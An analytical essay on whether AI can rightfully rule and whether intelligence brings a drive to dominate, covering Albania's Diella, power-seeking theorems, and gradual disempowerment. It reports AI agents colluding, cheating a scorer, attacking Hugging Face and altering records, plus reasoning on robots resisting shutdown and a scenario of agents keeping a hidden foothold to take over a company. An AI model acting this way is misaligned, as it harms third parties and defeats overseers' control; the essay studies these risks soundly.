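Suppose a city uses an AI to decide claims for housing support. It rejects a widow's claim and explains that her late husband's pension put her over the limit. She replies that the pension stopped when he died. The AI checks the records and reverses its decision. The example shows that software can give reasons and revise its orders, and any chatbot can produce a sentence that claims a right to be obeyed. It is still unclear whether the AI can answer for what it did.

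Revel and Pénigaud think language models can't hold authority. They argue that a model will produce a plausible justification for almost anything, so its explanations of its own choices are unreliable. They accept that people also make up self-serving reasons, but think judges and elected officials care about the principles they apply and can be held liable for misapplying them.

The unreliable explanations may be a temporary problem. Engineers could, for example, hold a system to published rules and to its own past decisions, much as courts follow precedent. Liability is a harder problem. If the widow lost her flat before the AI corrected its mistake, the city could compensate her and dismiss the manager who approved the system. The city could also switch the AI off, but that would hold the AI responsible only if something mattered to it.

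This could change if an AI became a moral agent, meaning a being that can understand right and wrong and deserve blame. The argument from category error would then fail, because the AI would no longer be just a tool, but it still wouldn't have a right to rule. Every competent adult can hold authority, but hardly any of them have it over you. When a passing stranger orders a smoker to put out her cigarette, Adams thinks a natural response is "Just who do you think you are?" On Darwall's account, such an AI would have every person's standing to object to being wronged and to blame wrongdoers, and we would have the same standing towards it. It would therefore be our equal, and would need an appointment, a contract or something similar before it had the authority to give us orders.

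### Who put it in charge?

One can object to AI rule without deciding whether machines could ever hold authority. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) applies the title to automated systems that people use to exercise power over others, by largely determining what those others may know and have, and what options are open to them. He thinks a system can also have power itself, even if it isn't conscious or a moral agent, as long as it substantially affects people, could do otherwise, and isn't under anyone else's effective control.

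Lazar argues that power over others needs justification even when it does good, because it threatens their freedom, equality and ability to govern themselves together. He sets three standards for it. The power must serve justified ends ("what"). Whoever uses it must follow proper procedures ("how"), such as treating like cases alike and letting people contest decisions. The people who use it must also have the authority to do so ("who").

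Lazar's example comes from the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments wanted phone apps to help trace people's contacts. To work properly on iPhones and Android phones, the apps needed a Bluetooth protocol developed by Apple and Google. The companies chose a design that protected privacy but couldn't support manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that this decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries, whether or not the companies balanced privacy and health correctly. A small manufacturer could reasonably reply that it is normally free to leave a feature out of its product, but Apple and Google's software ran nearly all the world's smartphones, so governments had no alternative.

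The same reasoning applies to alignment, the attempt to give AI systems the goals and values people want them to have. Lazar thinks work on alignment mostly addresses the "what" standard. Suppose a perfectly aligned AI set every rent in a city fairly. A tenant could still ask how to challenge her rent and who had given the AI the job.

Abiri (2024), in *Public Constitutional AI*, proposes an answer to the question of who gave an AI its authority. The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow a written list of principles, which it calls a constitution. Abiri wants the public to draft such a document, for instance through citizens' assemblies and public hearings, and wants the law to require developers to train their most advanced models on it. The AI's authority would then come partly from the people who had to follow its orders, as a statute's does. But Abiri accepts that even clear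 principles often leave the reasoning behind a particular decision obscure, so a tenant might know the AI's rules and still be unable to tell why her rent went up.

Revel and Pénigaud raise a different problem for a superintelligence that people had properly authorised. People normally authorise a government on conditions, as relative equals who can judge its decisions and change their minds. If they came to believe that an AI's judgement was superior, nobody would seem qualified to resist it, and their authorisation would become unconditional. Even if the AI never resisted removal and its off switch worked, people might feel they had no right to use it.

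This seems too strong as a claim about what people would be entitled to do. A client can dismiss a lawyer because he is rude or because she would rather handle the case herself, even if he knows far more law than she does. People could withdraw an AI's authority for similar reasons without claiming to be cleverer than it. The argument is more convincing as a prediction. Once most people believed the AI knew best, anyone who objected to one of its policies would seem ignorant.

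### Albania's virtual minister

Albania has come closest to giving a machine public office. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his cabinet. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, a Greek news report, Rama said Diella would manage and award all public tenders, making them "100%" free of corruption. The government gave no details of how humans would oversee it. Diella began as a chatbot that helped people use the state's online services.

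Diella had much less legal standing than its title suggested. The Bulgarian report *В Албания заведоха дело срещу виртуалния министър* explains that the president signed individual decrees for 16 ministers but none for Diella. The decree that appointed Rama made him responsible for setting it up and running it. Rama has also played down its role. Digi24's *Țara considerată laboratorul Europei unde inteligența artificială combate (sau ascunde) corupția*, citing the Spanish newspaper El País, quotes him as saying that the government was delegating only the rapid processing of data to Diella, not final decisions. Opposition politicians asked whom the police would arrest if the minister made a mistake or helped a fraud, and suggested it would be the programmer.

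Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court, which rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November. *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026), an Albanian report on the judgment, says the court found that Diella is a platform with no legal personality and no capacity to act independently, and that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet. The court held that using a technological tool can't create, extend, transfer or replace a public power. The official or body that legally holds the power remains answerable for what it does through AI.

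The court came close to endorsing the view that tools can't hold authority, but only as a matter of Albanian law. It turned down the request because of limits on its own jurisdiction, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* reports, without ruling that the arrangement was constitutional. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down, according to *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026).

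It is still hard to say what Diella does. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026), published a year after the appointment, cites a Balkan Investigative Reporting Network investigation that found its role in tenders unclear. The head of the procurement agency told the network that the project was still in development and its technical specifications were barely finished. The government had never named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions. The court's principle helps with this lack of a responsible person, but an official who signed whatever the system recommended would be answering for choices he hadn't really made.

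Diella told parliament in a pre-recorded video that it had no personal ambitions or interests, but the people who run it may have had some. Prosecutors allege that officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built and operates Diella, rigged tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes. The agency's director was charged and placed under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella itself for this. Still, the case shows that a machine's lack of personal interests does little to protect the public if the people who control it act on their own.

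### What obedience and approval show

People will sometimes obey a machine they have good reason to distrust. In a 2016 experiment at Georgia Tech, Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide volunteers to a meeting room, then filled the corridor with artificial smoke and set off an alarm. All 26 volunteers followed the robot towards an unfamiliar exit instead of leaving the way they had come in, although it had just guided half of them badly. The robot had de facto authority for a few minutes, though it had no right to direct anyone.

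Surveys measure approval, which is different from both authority and obedience. In 2021 IE University in Spain asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of their national parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data. About 51% of the Europeans were in favour, including 66% of the Spanish respondents, while 69% of the British ones were against. The result is hard to interpret because the question combined having fewer politicians, which is popular in many countries, with having an AI in parliament, and because humans would have kept the remaining seats.

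An experiment by Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich, published in 2020, separated the options more clearly by asking 572 people to judge different ways of making decisions in the European Union. Participants considered the existing arrangements with human politicians the most democratic. They rated politicians working with an AI about as highly as politicians alone for the quality of the process and its results, and rated an AI deciding alone as the least legitimate. Both studies predate ChatGPT, so opinion may well have changed since.

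Even a current survey with a large majority would show only that an AI's rule was legitimate in Weber's sense, meaning that people accepted its claim to rule. That matters in practice, as Abiri points out, because a ruler without that acceptance has to rely on surveillance and force. It may also matter morally, since Lazar thinks that authority over important institutions should come from the people they serve. But people who approve of an AI in a survey haven't authorised it to do anything. They haven't agreed on what it may decide or for how long, and they can't withdraw their approval if it governs badly.

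## Whether intelligence brings dominance with it

Diella told the Albanian parliament that it had no personal ambitions, and there was little reason to doubt this. Many scientists expect the same of machines far more capable than Diella. They think people who fear AI rule confuse intelligence, which is an ability, with the wish to be in charge, which is a motive that evolution gave to some animals, including us. If these scientists are right, a machine could outdo us at everything and still have no interest in ruling us.

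People sometimes also call this confusion a category error, but it concerns only whether machines would try to take control or end up with it, not whether their orders could be rightful.

### An ability and a motive

The psychologist Steven Pinker gave one of the best-known versions of the argument. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He has also remarked that the people who tell these stories never seem to imagine AI developing along female lines, able to solve problems but with no wish to dominate anyone. His argument goes roughly like this:

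1. Intelligence is the ability to find new ways of reaching a goal.
2. The goal itself has to come from somewhere else.
3. So a machine won't want to depose its masters, however intelligent it is, unless something other than its intelligence gives it that goal.

Yann LeCun, who was then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador added an account of where the goal comes from in animals. Their article of 2019, Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, argues that:

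1. Intelligence helps an animal get what it wants, much as horns do, but doesn't determine what it wants.
2. Animals want to survive, and some want to dominate, because natural selection built those drives into them.
3. AI systems haven't been through natural selection.
4. So they have no drive to survive or to dominate, and will serve whatever goals we set for them.

LeCun and Zador think it is natural for primates like us to confuse intelligence with dominance, because our ancestors used intelligence to rise in rank within violent groups. Other clever animals live differently. Female Asian elephants form close groups with no clear ranking, while the males fight each other over mates. Orangutans mostly live alone, and only the males compete. LeCun and Zador infer that the urge to dominate is tied more closely to testosterone than to intelligence.

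The elephants do show that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to dominate others. But the premises support only the first part of the argument's conclusion, that a machine with no evolved drives wouldn't crave power. Such a machine could still have a goal that its builders never meant to give it. A hospital program told to shorten the waiting list might remove the patients who are slowest to answer letters. LeCun and Zador cite Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to harm a human, as recognition that we can choose a machine's goals, but Asimov's stories are largely about how such laws go wrong.

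"Category error" is also too strong a name for the mistake, because LeCun and Zador are making a claim about causes. They argue that natural selection produces the drive to dominate and that building an AI doesn't. If machines were the kind of thing that can't have this drive, the argument wouldn't need evidence from elephants.

This seems typical of the wider debate. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break down the arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, including 209 conclusions about whether AI threatens human existence. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody could control a superintelligence permanently, agree on what AI can do now and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. They disagree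 about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Definitions and values mattered much more when guests discussed AI companions. One podcast is a narrow sample, but if the finding holds more widely, evidence could settle much of the dispute.

### Wolves, dogs and feral machines

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI is subject to natural selection. Boudry and Friederich (2024), in *The Selfish Machine?*, explain that he starts from three conditions set out by the biologist Richard Lewontin. Natural selection happens wherever individuals vary, some leave more copies than others, and the copies inherit what made the difference. These conditions don't require genes or flesh. AI systems differ from each other, companies copy the successful ones, and later versions resemble earlier ones.

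Hendrycks expects competition to make people hand over more and more decisions to AI, because companies and armies that do so will beat those that don't. People will also choose whichever systems work best, and he thinks these will tend to be "deceptive, power-seeking, and follow weak moral constraints", even if nobody wants that result.

Boudry and Friederich, both philosophers, reply that breeding is a better comparison than life in the wild:

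1. Blind selection usually makes creatures selfish, because those that look after themselves leave more offspring.
2. When breeders decide which animals reproduce, the animals develop the traits that the breeders want.
3. People decide which AI systems to build, copy and release.
4. People mostly want AI that is obedient and harmless.
5. So competition between AI systems needn't make them selfish or eager to dominate.

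Dogs and wolves both meet Lewontin's three conditions. Most dogs are friendly because for thousands of years people have killed the ones that attacked humans, or kept them from breeding. So we can't tell from these conditions alone whether an evolving AI will be more like a dog or a wolf. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, whose gloomy conclusion depends on selection being blind.

The fourth premise is the weakest. Some armies will want lethal machines, just as some breeders want vicious dogs. Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" describes only who controls reproduction, not whether the result is safe. They admit that companies under pressure might breed traits that nobody asked for, but point out that competition has made flying safer. Passengers avoid airlines that crash, and the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 helped to bankrupt Pan Am by exposing its poor security.

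However, passengers hear about crashes, while someone who buys an AI assistant may never learn that it hides its mistakes. They may even prefer it to a more honest rival because it seems to make fewer of them. Competition then rewards the appearance of honesty. A related worry is that engineers don't understand how modern AI works inside. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders knew nothing about genes either, but they also mention that breeders often produced poisonous potatoes by accident, which makes the comparison less reassuring.

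Breeding also has limits. Human Progress' *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a popular version of the argument, notes that cattle and pigs still fight for their lives after thousands of years of domestication. It suggests that AI developers take as their model a cow in one of Douglas Adams's novels that sincerely wants to be eaten, since an AI should never resist being switched off. An AI has no instincts from wild ancestors to breed out, but language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it about people who lie, compete and cling to life. Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, accepts that models can copy the behaviour of deceptive humans but calls this only the appearance of deception because the model has nothing to gain, a distinction that may make little difference to the person it misleads.

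A clever enough animal might also fool its breeder. An AI that understood what people were selecting for could act tame until its release. Boudry and Friederich reply that it would do this only if it were already selfish, so the argument is circular. This is a good reply to Hendrycks, who needs selection to explain the selfishness. But it fails if an AI could have some other reason to hide what it would do, and they leave the main candidate, instrumental convergence, outside the scope of their paper.

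Both sides agree that blind selection could take over if AI systems escaped human control and began copying themselves and competing for computing power, as it does when farm animals go feral. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry call this an "ecosystem" scenario, as opposed to a "breeder" one in which people control reproduction. They think current trends may soon make it possible, and the Hungarian research network HUN-REN quotes Müller's warning that evolving AI "will be particularly hard to control". Boudry thinks AI is much further from that point, but he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating AI.

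### Control as a means to something else

Even a perfectly domesticated AI might have a reason to resist being switched off. Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) quotes his summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." The robot needs only a goal and enough intelligence to see that being switched off would prevent it from reaching that goal, even if it has no survival instinct.

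Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different goals have the same reasons to keep running and to gain resources and control. Bostrom named this thesis instrumental convergence. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) lists what Bostrom expects almost any agent to find useful: preserving itself, keeping its present goals, improving its mind, perfecting its technology and acquiring resources.

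Pinker's definition of intelligence helps this argument. If intelligence is the ability to find ways of reaching a goal, a more intelligent machine will be better at noticing that controlling its surroundings is one way to reach its goal. It could seek control without wanting to dominate anyone, much as a person can seek money without being greedy.

In a toy example, a household robot that lets its owner switch it off spends the day in a cupboard. If it stays on, it can either clean the kitchen or weed the garden. We don't know which of the three outcomes the robot prefers, so we treat each as equally likely to be its favourite. Being switched off is then best for it one time in three, and staying on is best two times in three. If staying on offered ten outcomes instead of two, it would be best ten times in eleven. Staying on is more often best because it leads to more of the outcomes the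 robot might prefer, even though the robot doesn't value staying on for its own sake.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a formal version of this idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). They studied agents that move between states of a simplified world, where a "reward function" assigns each state a number of points. A state gives an agent power, roughly, if the agent could do well from there on average across many goals. They showed that in worlds with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it best to keep options open, which often means avoiding shutdown.

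"Most" here means most of the ways to distribute a set of scores among the outcomes. Suppose the cupboard is worth 5 points to the robot, the kitchen 3 and the garden 1, so it prefers to be switched off. Of the six ways to distribute those scores, two give the cupboard the 5, and staying on is best in the other four. The same is true of any three different scores. The theorem doesn't depend on which scores we start with, but it does give equal weight to every way of distributing them.

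The theorem describes what to expect from goals chosen blindly, so it matters most if training gives AI goals more or less at random. Engineers don't choose a robot's goals by shuffling scores, and if they can make 95 robots in every 100 prefer the cupboard whenever the owner reaches for the switch, only five will have a reason to resist. The theorem also describes agents that always choose the best available action, which real systems don't, as Turner and his colleagues acknowledged. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the result to some agents that choose less well.

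In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested Bostrom's list by giving an imaginary agent random desires and using decision theory to work out which choices it would tend to favour. The agent leaned towards choices that left less to chance, preserved its present desires, and gave it more choices later. Gallow found no tendency towards the other things on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the argument supports a prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

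David Thorstad is also sceptical, arguing in *What Power-Seeking Theorems Do Not Show* that the leading theorems fall well short of showing that AI would disempower humanity. An agent can have some reason to keep its options open without having enough reason to fight everyone who might close them.

We can see the gap by adding a penalty for resistance to the toy case. Suppose the robot values each of the three outcomes at a random number between 0 and 1, and we subtract a penalty if it resists its owner, to reflect the effort or the risk of a worse punishment. With no penalty, resisting leaves the robot better off two times in three, as before. With a penalty of 0.2, that falls to about 47% of the time, and with a penalty of 0.5, to about 21%. For most machines, the effort and risk of fighting the whole human race would presumably far outweigh the value of a goal like a clean kitchen.

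But how much a robot loses by disabling its own switch depends on how capable it is. One that could do it quietly would lose almost nothing, and we would be back to two times in three. Greater intelligence could make an existing motive worth acting on, even though it wouldn't give the robot a new one. This is probably the best reason to think that intelligence and control are connected after all.

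Benthall objects that wanting to become more capable is not enough to make it happen. In Bostrom's model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it, divided by how hard it is to improve. If a system that is twice as intelligent can put in twice the effort, and improvements stay equally hard to find, growth is exponential. If improvements also become twice as hard, the system improves no faster than before. Benthall adds that a mind can't improve its predictions indefinitely just by rewriting itself, because at some point it needs faster hardware and better data from outside. These limits would slow a system that had to improve itself alone, though companies are keen to supply AI with the hardware and data.

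Boudry's more basic objection is that the word "goal" is misleading. He says an animal's goals stay with it in every situation and are tied to a sense of self, while a program's goals are narrow and temporary, and the program will sit idle forever if nobody asks it for anything. This fits a chatbot that answers one question and stops, but it less clearly fits an AI agent, a program that works through a long task by itself and may run for days. One of Boudry's readers made this point in reply and mentioned an incident from the summer of 2026.

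### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on hacking exercises. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days on its premises to find out why. They came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

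Roughly a third of the exercises had no valid solution, which their designers hadn't intended. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they wrongly believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Hundreds of agents broke into a company's systems, and the investigators concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer".

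The agents showed no desire to rule, and Pinker could reasonably say that he never expected any. But they sought information, access and allies because these helped them pass, and many tried to alter the records of what they had done. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. Of the 533 agents active on the main message board during the attack, more than 90% quickly joined in. Instrumental convergence predicts roughly this pattern, in which an ordinary goal leads an agent to seek control.

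Self-preservation is harder to find. Some agents accepted a high risk of failing their own exercise so that the others could learn something, and a few ended their own runs as a result. The selfish creatures Hendrycks fears wouldn't do that. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to cooperate in certain cases, which might explain it. The investigators didn't examine how training had produced the behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, so the incident is weak evidence about how far such a search for control would go.

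Boudry is right that none of these agents did anything until someone gave it a task. They were also domesticated in his and Friederich's sense, since OpenAI had built and launched them all, but neither fact protected Hugging Face from them.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). She thinks the incident was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She imagines a later group of agents keeping a hidden foothold inside an AI company, then drawing in newer models and gradually taking control of the company's work. She admits that the July agents weren't trying very hard to hide from people, only from the scorer. "Halfway" is hard to assess, because nobody has a scale for measuring progress from cheating on a test to taking over the world, and the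 second half may be much harder. But agents could take every step in her scenario just to get a better score.

Because ability and motive are distinct, a clever machine need not want power. People could still lose control to machines with other goals, or with none.

### Control without a struggle

The last possibility doesn't require an AI to resist anyone. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a page by Katja Grace and colleagues, sets out the reasoning like this:

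1. AI systems will become much better than humans at making decisions.
2. So people will probably leave most decisions to AI wherever competence matters.
3. AI systems will also be able to make many decisions that nobody gave them, because they can manipulate situations.
4. If AI systems make most decisions, humans will lose control of the future.
5. If humans don't control the future, it will be bad by human standards.

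The third premise brings back something like a struggle, but people could lose control without one. AI Impacts notes that the AI needn't think better than we do, because being cheaper or faster might be enough. Suppose an insurer's staff can properly check 200 claims a day. If its AI settles 400 claims a day, they can check half of them, but if it settles 20,000, they can check only 1%. They still have the right to overrule any decision, and the AI may be no better at judging claims than they are.

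The main counterargument is that people already own software far superior to them and don't seem to lose power as a result. An accountant's spreadsheet does more arithmetic in a second than she could do in a year, but she decides what to use it for and will notice if the total is absurd. So the fourth premise depends on both the share of decisions and whether people can still judge the results and act on what they find.

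LeCun has compared future AI to a politician's staff, who are often cleverer than their boss but mostly don't want the job. He may well be right about what they want, but a minister who reads only what her staff give her can end up making very few real choices, even if all of them are loyal. In 2023 Cotra offered a darker comparison, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it, with no trusted adult to advise him. He can't tell which candidates have his interests at heart from interviews or trial periods. The minister is better off than the child because she can probably recognise bad advice in at least some subjects and can ask a second adviser about the rest.

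Jan Kulveit and colleagues extended the argument to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). Governments and companies respond to ordinary people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI did most of the work, these institutions would need people less and could gradually stop doing what people want, even if no AI had ever sought power. For example, a government that got most of its money by taxing a few AI companies might worry more about those companies than about its voters.

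Some governments funded mainly by oil neglect their people. But Norway has earned a great deal from oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong when it found oil. People who see the danger in time can also pass laws about who must make which decisions. They might not keep those laws, though, if rival countries did without them and grew faster.

The fifth premise is the least secure. A future that humans don't control could be good or bad for them, depending on what the systems in charge do, and the argument gives no separate reason to expect the worst. Either way, people would have little means of correcting a mistake.

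When Wijk and colleagues investigated the Hugging Face attack, they had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they handed much of the reading over to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but they missed some errors for a long time, and in practice they had to defer to the agents to a substantial extent. They noticed no lies, but they weren't confident that they would have caught them. Nobody forced them to rely on the agents, and they say they couldn't have done the work in the time available without them.

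## Catastrophes that need no superior machine

The people who investigated the Hugging Face attack relied on AI agents to save time, although they didn't think the agents were better investigators. People can come to depend on a machine they consider far less capable than themselves, and such a machine can also kill them. The faulty drug pumps in the hospital example weren't better than a nurse at anything that mattered.

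A simple test separates risks like this from those that really do require a superior machine. A risk is independent of superiority if it meets two conditions:

1. The harm would still follow if the AI were no better than humans in general.
2. The harm would still follow whatever anyone believed about the AI's rank.

The faulty pumps meet both conditions. The second condition matters because even a false belief in a machine's superiority can do damage. Suppose ministers put an AI in charge of a country's dams because they think it is wiser than any engineer, and it floods a valley. The AI may be stupid, but the flood wouldn't have happened without the ministers' belief. If they had chosen the AI because it was cheap, the flood would have been independent of superiority.

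People can trust a machine without thinking it is superior to them. Most people leave a building when the smoke alarm sounds, for example, and an officer who acts on a false missile warning may trust the warning system in the same way.

### How much ability each catastrophe needs

A machine that is no better than humans overall can still be far better at one thing. Some catastrophes need no superhuman ability, some need it in one or a few fields, and some need it in nearly every field. The table sorts seven catastrophes by the minimum superhuman ability each would need.

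| Catastrophe | Least superhuman ability needed | What more ability would add |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | None, if a malicious person gets expert-level help | A disease worse than human experts could design |
| Attack on infrastructure | None, since human hackers already do this | Many more attacks at once |
| Autonomous weapons | None, if they can find and hit targets | Faster and better coordinated attacks |
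| False nuclear warning | None, since a faulty program is enough | Perhaps fewer false alarms, but more trust in each one |
| AI-assisted coup | None in any one job, but adequate skill in many | Less need for human helpers |
| Gradual handover | None, if the AI is cheap and fast | More reason to hand over decisions, and less ability to check them |
| Takeover against human resistance | General, or narrow in a few decisive fields | A better chance of success |

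A coup is probably the least obvious of these catastrophes. People who seize a government normally need soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries, and some coups have failed because too many of these people refused. AI systems that did these jobs passably would remove much of that obstacle, even if each was worse at the job than the person it replaced.

The gradual handover meets the first condition but not always the second. An insurer may let its AI settle claims because it is fast, whatever anyone thinks of its judgement. But if people hand over decisions because they think the AI knows best, their belief in its superiority helps cause the handover.

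Even a takeover might not require a superintelligence. Yampolskiy (2020) says in *Human ≠ AGI* that an AI can be dangerous without being general, as long as it is superior to humans "in a few strategic domains". He doesn't list these domains, but hacking and weapons design seem plausible.

A takeover also requires more than cleverness. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares a sudden AI takeover to Chile's 1973 coup, in which the military overthrew President Salvador Allende and began a 17-year dictatorship. Because the generals had the army, they didn't need to be cleverer than Allende's supporters.

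Someone can therefore have a low opinion of AI and still be very afraid of it. Xie (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence will not Replace Humans but Could Destroy Them*, considers AI essentially no different from a stone axe. Xie thinks AI has "instrumental rationality", or skill at finding means to an end, but lacks the "value rationality" needed to judge whether an end is worth pursuing. Xie concludes that AI can never replace humans but that people could destroy humanity by misusing it. Xie's claim that language models can't directly affect the real world is harder to accept after the Hugging Face attack.

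### Misuse, failure and competence

Researchers have proposed many other ways to sort the risks of AI. Chin uses seven dimensions, of which intent and competence matter most here. Intent is about whether anyone means to do harm. Competence is about whether the AI succeeds at something we don't want or fails at something we do want. Combining the two gives four cases:

| | The AI succeeds at something harmful | The AI fails at something useful |
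|---|---|---|
| Someone intends harm | A chemistry program helps a poisoner | A saboteur's program spreads far beyond its target |
| Nobody intends harm | Trading programs follow their instructions and crash a market | Drug pumps deliver a thousand times the right dose |

The market crash happened on 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion. Chin describes how one very large sell order set off further selling by high-speed trading programs. These programs traded far faster than people but could do almost nothing else. Each may have worked as its owner intended, so someone who tested them separately might have found nothing wrong.

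Chin examines six catastrophic risks in detail, and doesn't treat an AI's failure at its job as the typical cause of any of them. Chin included three of them (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and sudden loss of control) because AI companies already test their models for the relevant abilities. These tests are useful, but a company that looks only for dangerous abilities won't find a program that is dangerous because it is bad at its job.

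### Central and peripheral systems

John Sotos, a doctor and retired US Air Force colonel, makes the most detailed argument that superintelligence is the wrong thing to worry about first. He calls the intelligence itself a "central system", to distinguish it from the peripheral systems through which it acts. Sotos argues roughly like this:

1. An intelligence that can neither communicate nor move anything can't hurt anybody.
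2. So any intelligence that does harm does it through peripheral systems.
3. Peripheral systems that could end civilisation, such as nuclear weapons and biotechnology, already exist, and humans control them.
4. Savant software, superhuman in only a few domains, makes some of these systems easier to use.
5. So for any existing peripheral system, a human with a savant can cause a catastrophe before a superintelligence can.
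6. So we should spend our limited resources on peripheral systems and savants first.

The first step is true but not very reassuring, because Sotos counts words as a peripheral system. His example is Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense*, which helped start the American Revolution. By this standard, nearly every AI in use already has a way to affect the world.

Sotos supports the second step with the example of Joseph Stalin, whose state security apparatus killed about a million people in 1937 and 1938. Stalin couldn't have done this in Switzerland, even with the same brain. However, the Soviet security services killed far fewer people under his successors, so their deadliness, unlike an asteroid's, also depended on who was in charge.

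The fifth step relies partly on the definition of a superintelligence, which must excel in virtually all domains, including biology. Sotos infers that software with superhuman skill in biology must exist first. But both could arrive together, so the definition shows only that the skill can't arrive later than the superintelligence. Today's leading models also don't fit either of his categories very well, since the same model can write software and answer questions about chemistry but fail at something a child can do. Its developer may also withhold some of its abilities from the public, so a malicious person might not get to use them before a more capable model exists.

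Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would foresee and evade any human defence, so securing laboratories and power grids against one would be pointless. Sotos replies that this security would protect us from humans even if no superintelligence ever appeared. He argues that even a superintelligence with a brilliant plan might have to wait for physical supplies, and people could use that time to stop it. He adds that snakes kill about 100,000 people a year despite having tiny brains.

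### Counting the people who could end civilisation

Sotos then tries to measure how much danger a superintelligence would add. Suppose that N people are each able to cause the collapse of civilisation, that they act independently, and that each has the same chance P of doing it in any given year. Civilisation survives a year only if all N of them fail to end it, which has a probability of (1 − P)^N. The probability that it survives y years is (1 − P)^(Ny). Setting this to one half and solving for y gives the median survival time:

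LD50 = ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P))

LD50 normally means the dose of a poison that kills half of those who take it. Sotos uses it to mean "lethal duration", the time by which civilisation has a 50% chance of having ended.

In his main example, 3,000 molecular biologists know how to end civilisation, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. Together they create a risk of about 0.3% a year, which gives civilisation a median survival time of 231 years. Adding a superintelligence exactly as dangerous as one biologist shortens that median by 28 days. If there were 30,000 biologists, the median would be 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than 7 hours.

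Sotos also considers a superintelligence that is 100 times as dangerous as a biologist. The formula treats it as 100 extra biologists, so the median falls only from 231 years to about 224, which he calls "hardly a newsworthy event".

The numbers are illustrations, and they vary with what one thinks an attack would require. If it takes only scientific knowledge, Sotos suggests that N might be 180,000, roughly the number of people who published at least five articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. The median would then be 3.8 years. If it takes a billion dollars, N might be 2,755, the number of people and families who had that much, and the median would be 251 years.

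The estimate of 3.8 years dates from August 2021, so its median has already passed. On those figures, civilisation had about a 40% chance of lasting until October 2026. Our survival is therefore only weak evidence that the figures are too pessimistic.

### An AI with a 5% chance

The reassuring result depends on how dangerous the superintelligence is. Sotos cites a 2008 survey in which researchers put the chance that a superintelligence would kill a billion people before 2100 at 5%. To favour his opponents' case, he supposes that an AI has a 5% chance of ending civilisation every year. That risk would equal the risk from 50,000 extra biologists, and he argues that a world with 50,000 such people is nearer and more likely than one with a murderous AI.

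He doesn't calculate how this AI would change the median of 231 years. Adding it to the 3,000 biologists cuts the median to about 13 years. Even spreading the 5% over the 92 years the survey covered lowers the median to about 195 years, a much larger loss than 28 days.

In another example, Sotos supposes that one of the 2,755 billionaires has a 15% chance of ending civilisation each year. He calculates that this one person would cut the median time until civilisation ends from 251 years to 4.2. A superintelligence as dangerous as that billionaire would have the same effect.

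The next table shows how the AI with a 5% annual chance would affect worlds with different numbers of dangerous people.

| Dangerous people | Median without the AI | Median with the AI | Lifespan lost | Added chance of collapse in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 231 years | 13 years | 218 years | 5.0 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 23 years | 8.5 years | 15 years | 4.9 percentage points |
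| 180,000 | 46 months | 36 months | 10 months | 4.2 percentage points |

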